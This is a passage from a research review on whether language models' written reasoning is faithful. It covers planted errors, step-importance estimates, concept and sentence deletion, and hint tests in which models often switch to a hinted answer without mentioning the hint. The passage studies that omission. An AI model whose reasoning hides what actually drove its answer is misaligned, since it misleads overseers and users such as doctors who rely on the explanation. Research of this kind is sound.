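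Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed the same order across the three datasets, with rates of 12.4%, 62.8% and 65.5%. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed far fewer errors, with 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. This model was more accurate on MMLU (52.4%) than on GSM8K (38.5%), so MMLU was easier for it and the order is as expected, although Jia and Mu treat the low MMLU rate as an exception to the relation with difficulty. Its rates are still much lower than expected from its accuracy and the other two models' results, so training matters as well as difficulty.

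The experiment only tests whether the text affects the answer. As Jia and Mu acknowledge, a model could ignore an error on an easy question because it can solve the problem internally, and its original reasoning might still have described that solution correctly.

### Which steps and concepts matter

Planting errors creates text that the model would not have written. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, left the reasoning as it was and measured how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. For the text so far $s$ and the next step $a$, the importance of the step is

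$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s)$$

where $V(s)$ is the probability that the model ends with its original answer if it continues from $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same probability once the step is in place. They estimated these probabilities by having the model continue 50 times from each point. A step counted as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed the probability by more than .1.

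Two steps in one geometry solution show how much importance can vary. In the first, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. In the second, it wrote that it might have misplaced a point, then found a sign error, and the probability rose from about .52 to .94.

Du and colleagues tested three small Qwen3 models on six sets of mathematics problems. Almost every response to competition problems from the AIME had at least one consequential step. A smaller share of responses did on the easier GSM8K and MATH500, where the models were often nearly certain of their answer from the start. This agrees with the planted-error results, but harder problems also tend to produce longer responses, which have more chances to contain a consequential step. Comparing the share of steps that are consequential would be fairer.

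A step can also be necessary but have zero importance. If a model always works out part of a logical expression correctly, writing that part down doesn't change the probability of the final answer, even though the answer depends on that part. Low importance on easy problems may therefore mean that the model reliably produces the right steps, not that it could do without them.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. This share tended to be higher on harder questions, meaning those that fewer of the six models answered correctly (rank correlation .408). For the MiniMax model, it was 3.5% on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones.

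Bolla and colleagues call this result exploratory because only 23 questions were hard. A bigger problem is that models change their answers more often on questions they are unsure about, even when nobody edits the question. If a model changes its answer 35% of the time when asked the same question again, deleting an irrelevant concept will appear to matter 35% of the time. Consistent with this, the share was lower for answers that were more stable over repeated runs (a rank correlation of −.466). The team had asked every question ten times, so they could have measured how often answers changed without any deletion and subtracted that rate.

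On easy questions, redundant evidence can also make the share misleadingly low, as it does when researchers remove words from a review.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, varied the evidence in short synthetic tasks and counted how often deleting one sentence of a model's reasoning changed its answer. When a review had a single clear cue, the answer changed 8% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2, 3% for Claude Opus and 18% for GPT-OSS-120B. When a review had conflicting cues, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, the figures were 28%, 35% and 30%. This resembles the higher saliency agreement on ambiguous texts and fits the idea that a step matters more when other evidence doesn't support the same answer.

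Factors other than conflict also matter. Deletions changed GPT-OSS's answer even more often in multistep arithmetic (43%). A fourth model, MiniMax-M2.5, changed its answer almost every time, whether it had one cue or two.

Some of these figures may reflect replies that contained no answer. On ordinary film reviews, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed o4-mini's answer 88.3% of the time, but a single sentence alone led to the original answer only 1.6% of the time. Guessing between the two possible labels would recover the original answer about half the time, so the 1.6% suggests that most replies had no usable label. If the deletion test counted such replies as changes, the 88.3% is too high.

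### Whether models mention a hint

A different test checks whether the reasoning mentions a known influence on the model's answer. The researcher adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and selects the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The researcher counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models on 300 MMLU questions and all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, using six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint's influence in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. The measured rate also depends on how responses are classified, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

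These results are a reason not to assume that reasoning on hard questions is faithful because the model needs it. But each overall rate combines MMLU with the harder GPQA questions, so it doesn't show whether models acknowledge hints less often as difficulty rises. If they do, the way the test selects cases could be part of the reason. Suppose a hint causes a model to change its answer on 20 questions and the model mentions the hint on 10 of them, a rate of 50%. On harder questions, the model might also switch to the hinted option another 10 times just because it is unsure. The test would count those switches as unacknowledged influence, and the rate would drop to 33% even though the model mentioned the hints that did influence it just as often.

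Even if the drop is real, written reasoning could still matter more on hard questions. Suppose a model gets a hard physics problem with a hint that the answer is B. It tries a calculation, gets C, changes a sign and gets B. The answer depends on the written calculation, since removing the sign change would alter the answer. But the reasoning never mentions that the hint led the model to look for a different sign.

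Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that the answers of three small models sometimes depended on written reasoning that failed to mention a hint. When they replaced this reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting. A separate analysis showed that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the written reasoning even though it never mentioned the hint.

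Zaman and Srivastava conclude that an omission can make an explanation incomplete rather than unfaithful, because no short text can list everything that influenced a model. They also found that models are more likely to mention a hint at least once if they get more attempts. With the professor hint, a Gemma model had a close to 0.9 chance of mentioning it in at least one of 16 responses.

This second result is less reassuring than it looks. If each response has only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is an 89% chance that at least one of 16 will mention it, but someone who reads a single response will usually not find out about it. More attempts also made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares. An omission can matter a great deal even if the rest of the explanation is accurate. For example, a doctor who reads a sound-looking argument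 for a diagnosis would want to know that the model had first seen a colleague's guess.

A hint can also make a hard question easy by supplying the answer before the reasoning starts. Du and colleagues tested this with 100 moral judgements from the Scruples dataset. Without a hint, 58% of a small Qwen3 model's responses had at least one consequential step. When the same questions came with a hint, the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time and only 15% of responses had a consequential step, so the reasoning was mostly superfluous.

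### Plausibility and faithfulness in opposite directions

As questions get harder, a model's written explanations can become less convincing but have more influence on its answers. The reasons for the right answer to an easy question are often common knowledge, so a model can write a good justification whether or not it used those reasons. On a hard question, the model is more likely to get a step wrong or miss the central point, as GPT-3 did with the puppy, but it is also more likely to depend on what it has written, including any mistakes.

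The evidence comes from separate studies. Saha and colleagues measured how well explanations supported a given answer, while most of the later studies measured how much a model's own answer depended on its reasoning. That dependence is only one part of faithfulness, because reasoning that affects the answer can still omit a hint the model used, and reasoning can be accurate even if the answer doesn't depend on it. To show that the two measures diverge, researchers would have to rate how well explanations support the answer and intervene on those same explanations, with difficulty measured separately for each model.

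The influence of written reasoning mostly rises from easy to hard instances, whereas agreement in the saliency study peaks in the middle. This difference comes partly from the definitions of difficulty. A classifier is often confidently wrong about hard-to-learn instances, whereas a model facing a hard exam question is usually unsure. If written reasoning is unnecessary because the model is confident before it starts, a confidently wrong language model should also write reasoning that has little effect on its answer.

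Readers can't easily tell from the text which steps had an effect. Du and colleagues trained language models to identify the steps that mattered in other models' solutions. On solutions with a correct final answer, these critics achieved only 10% to 20% of the maximum score possible given the measurement noise. They did considerably better on solutions with a wrong final answer, where the decisive step was often the one that stated that answer.
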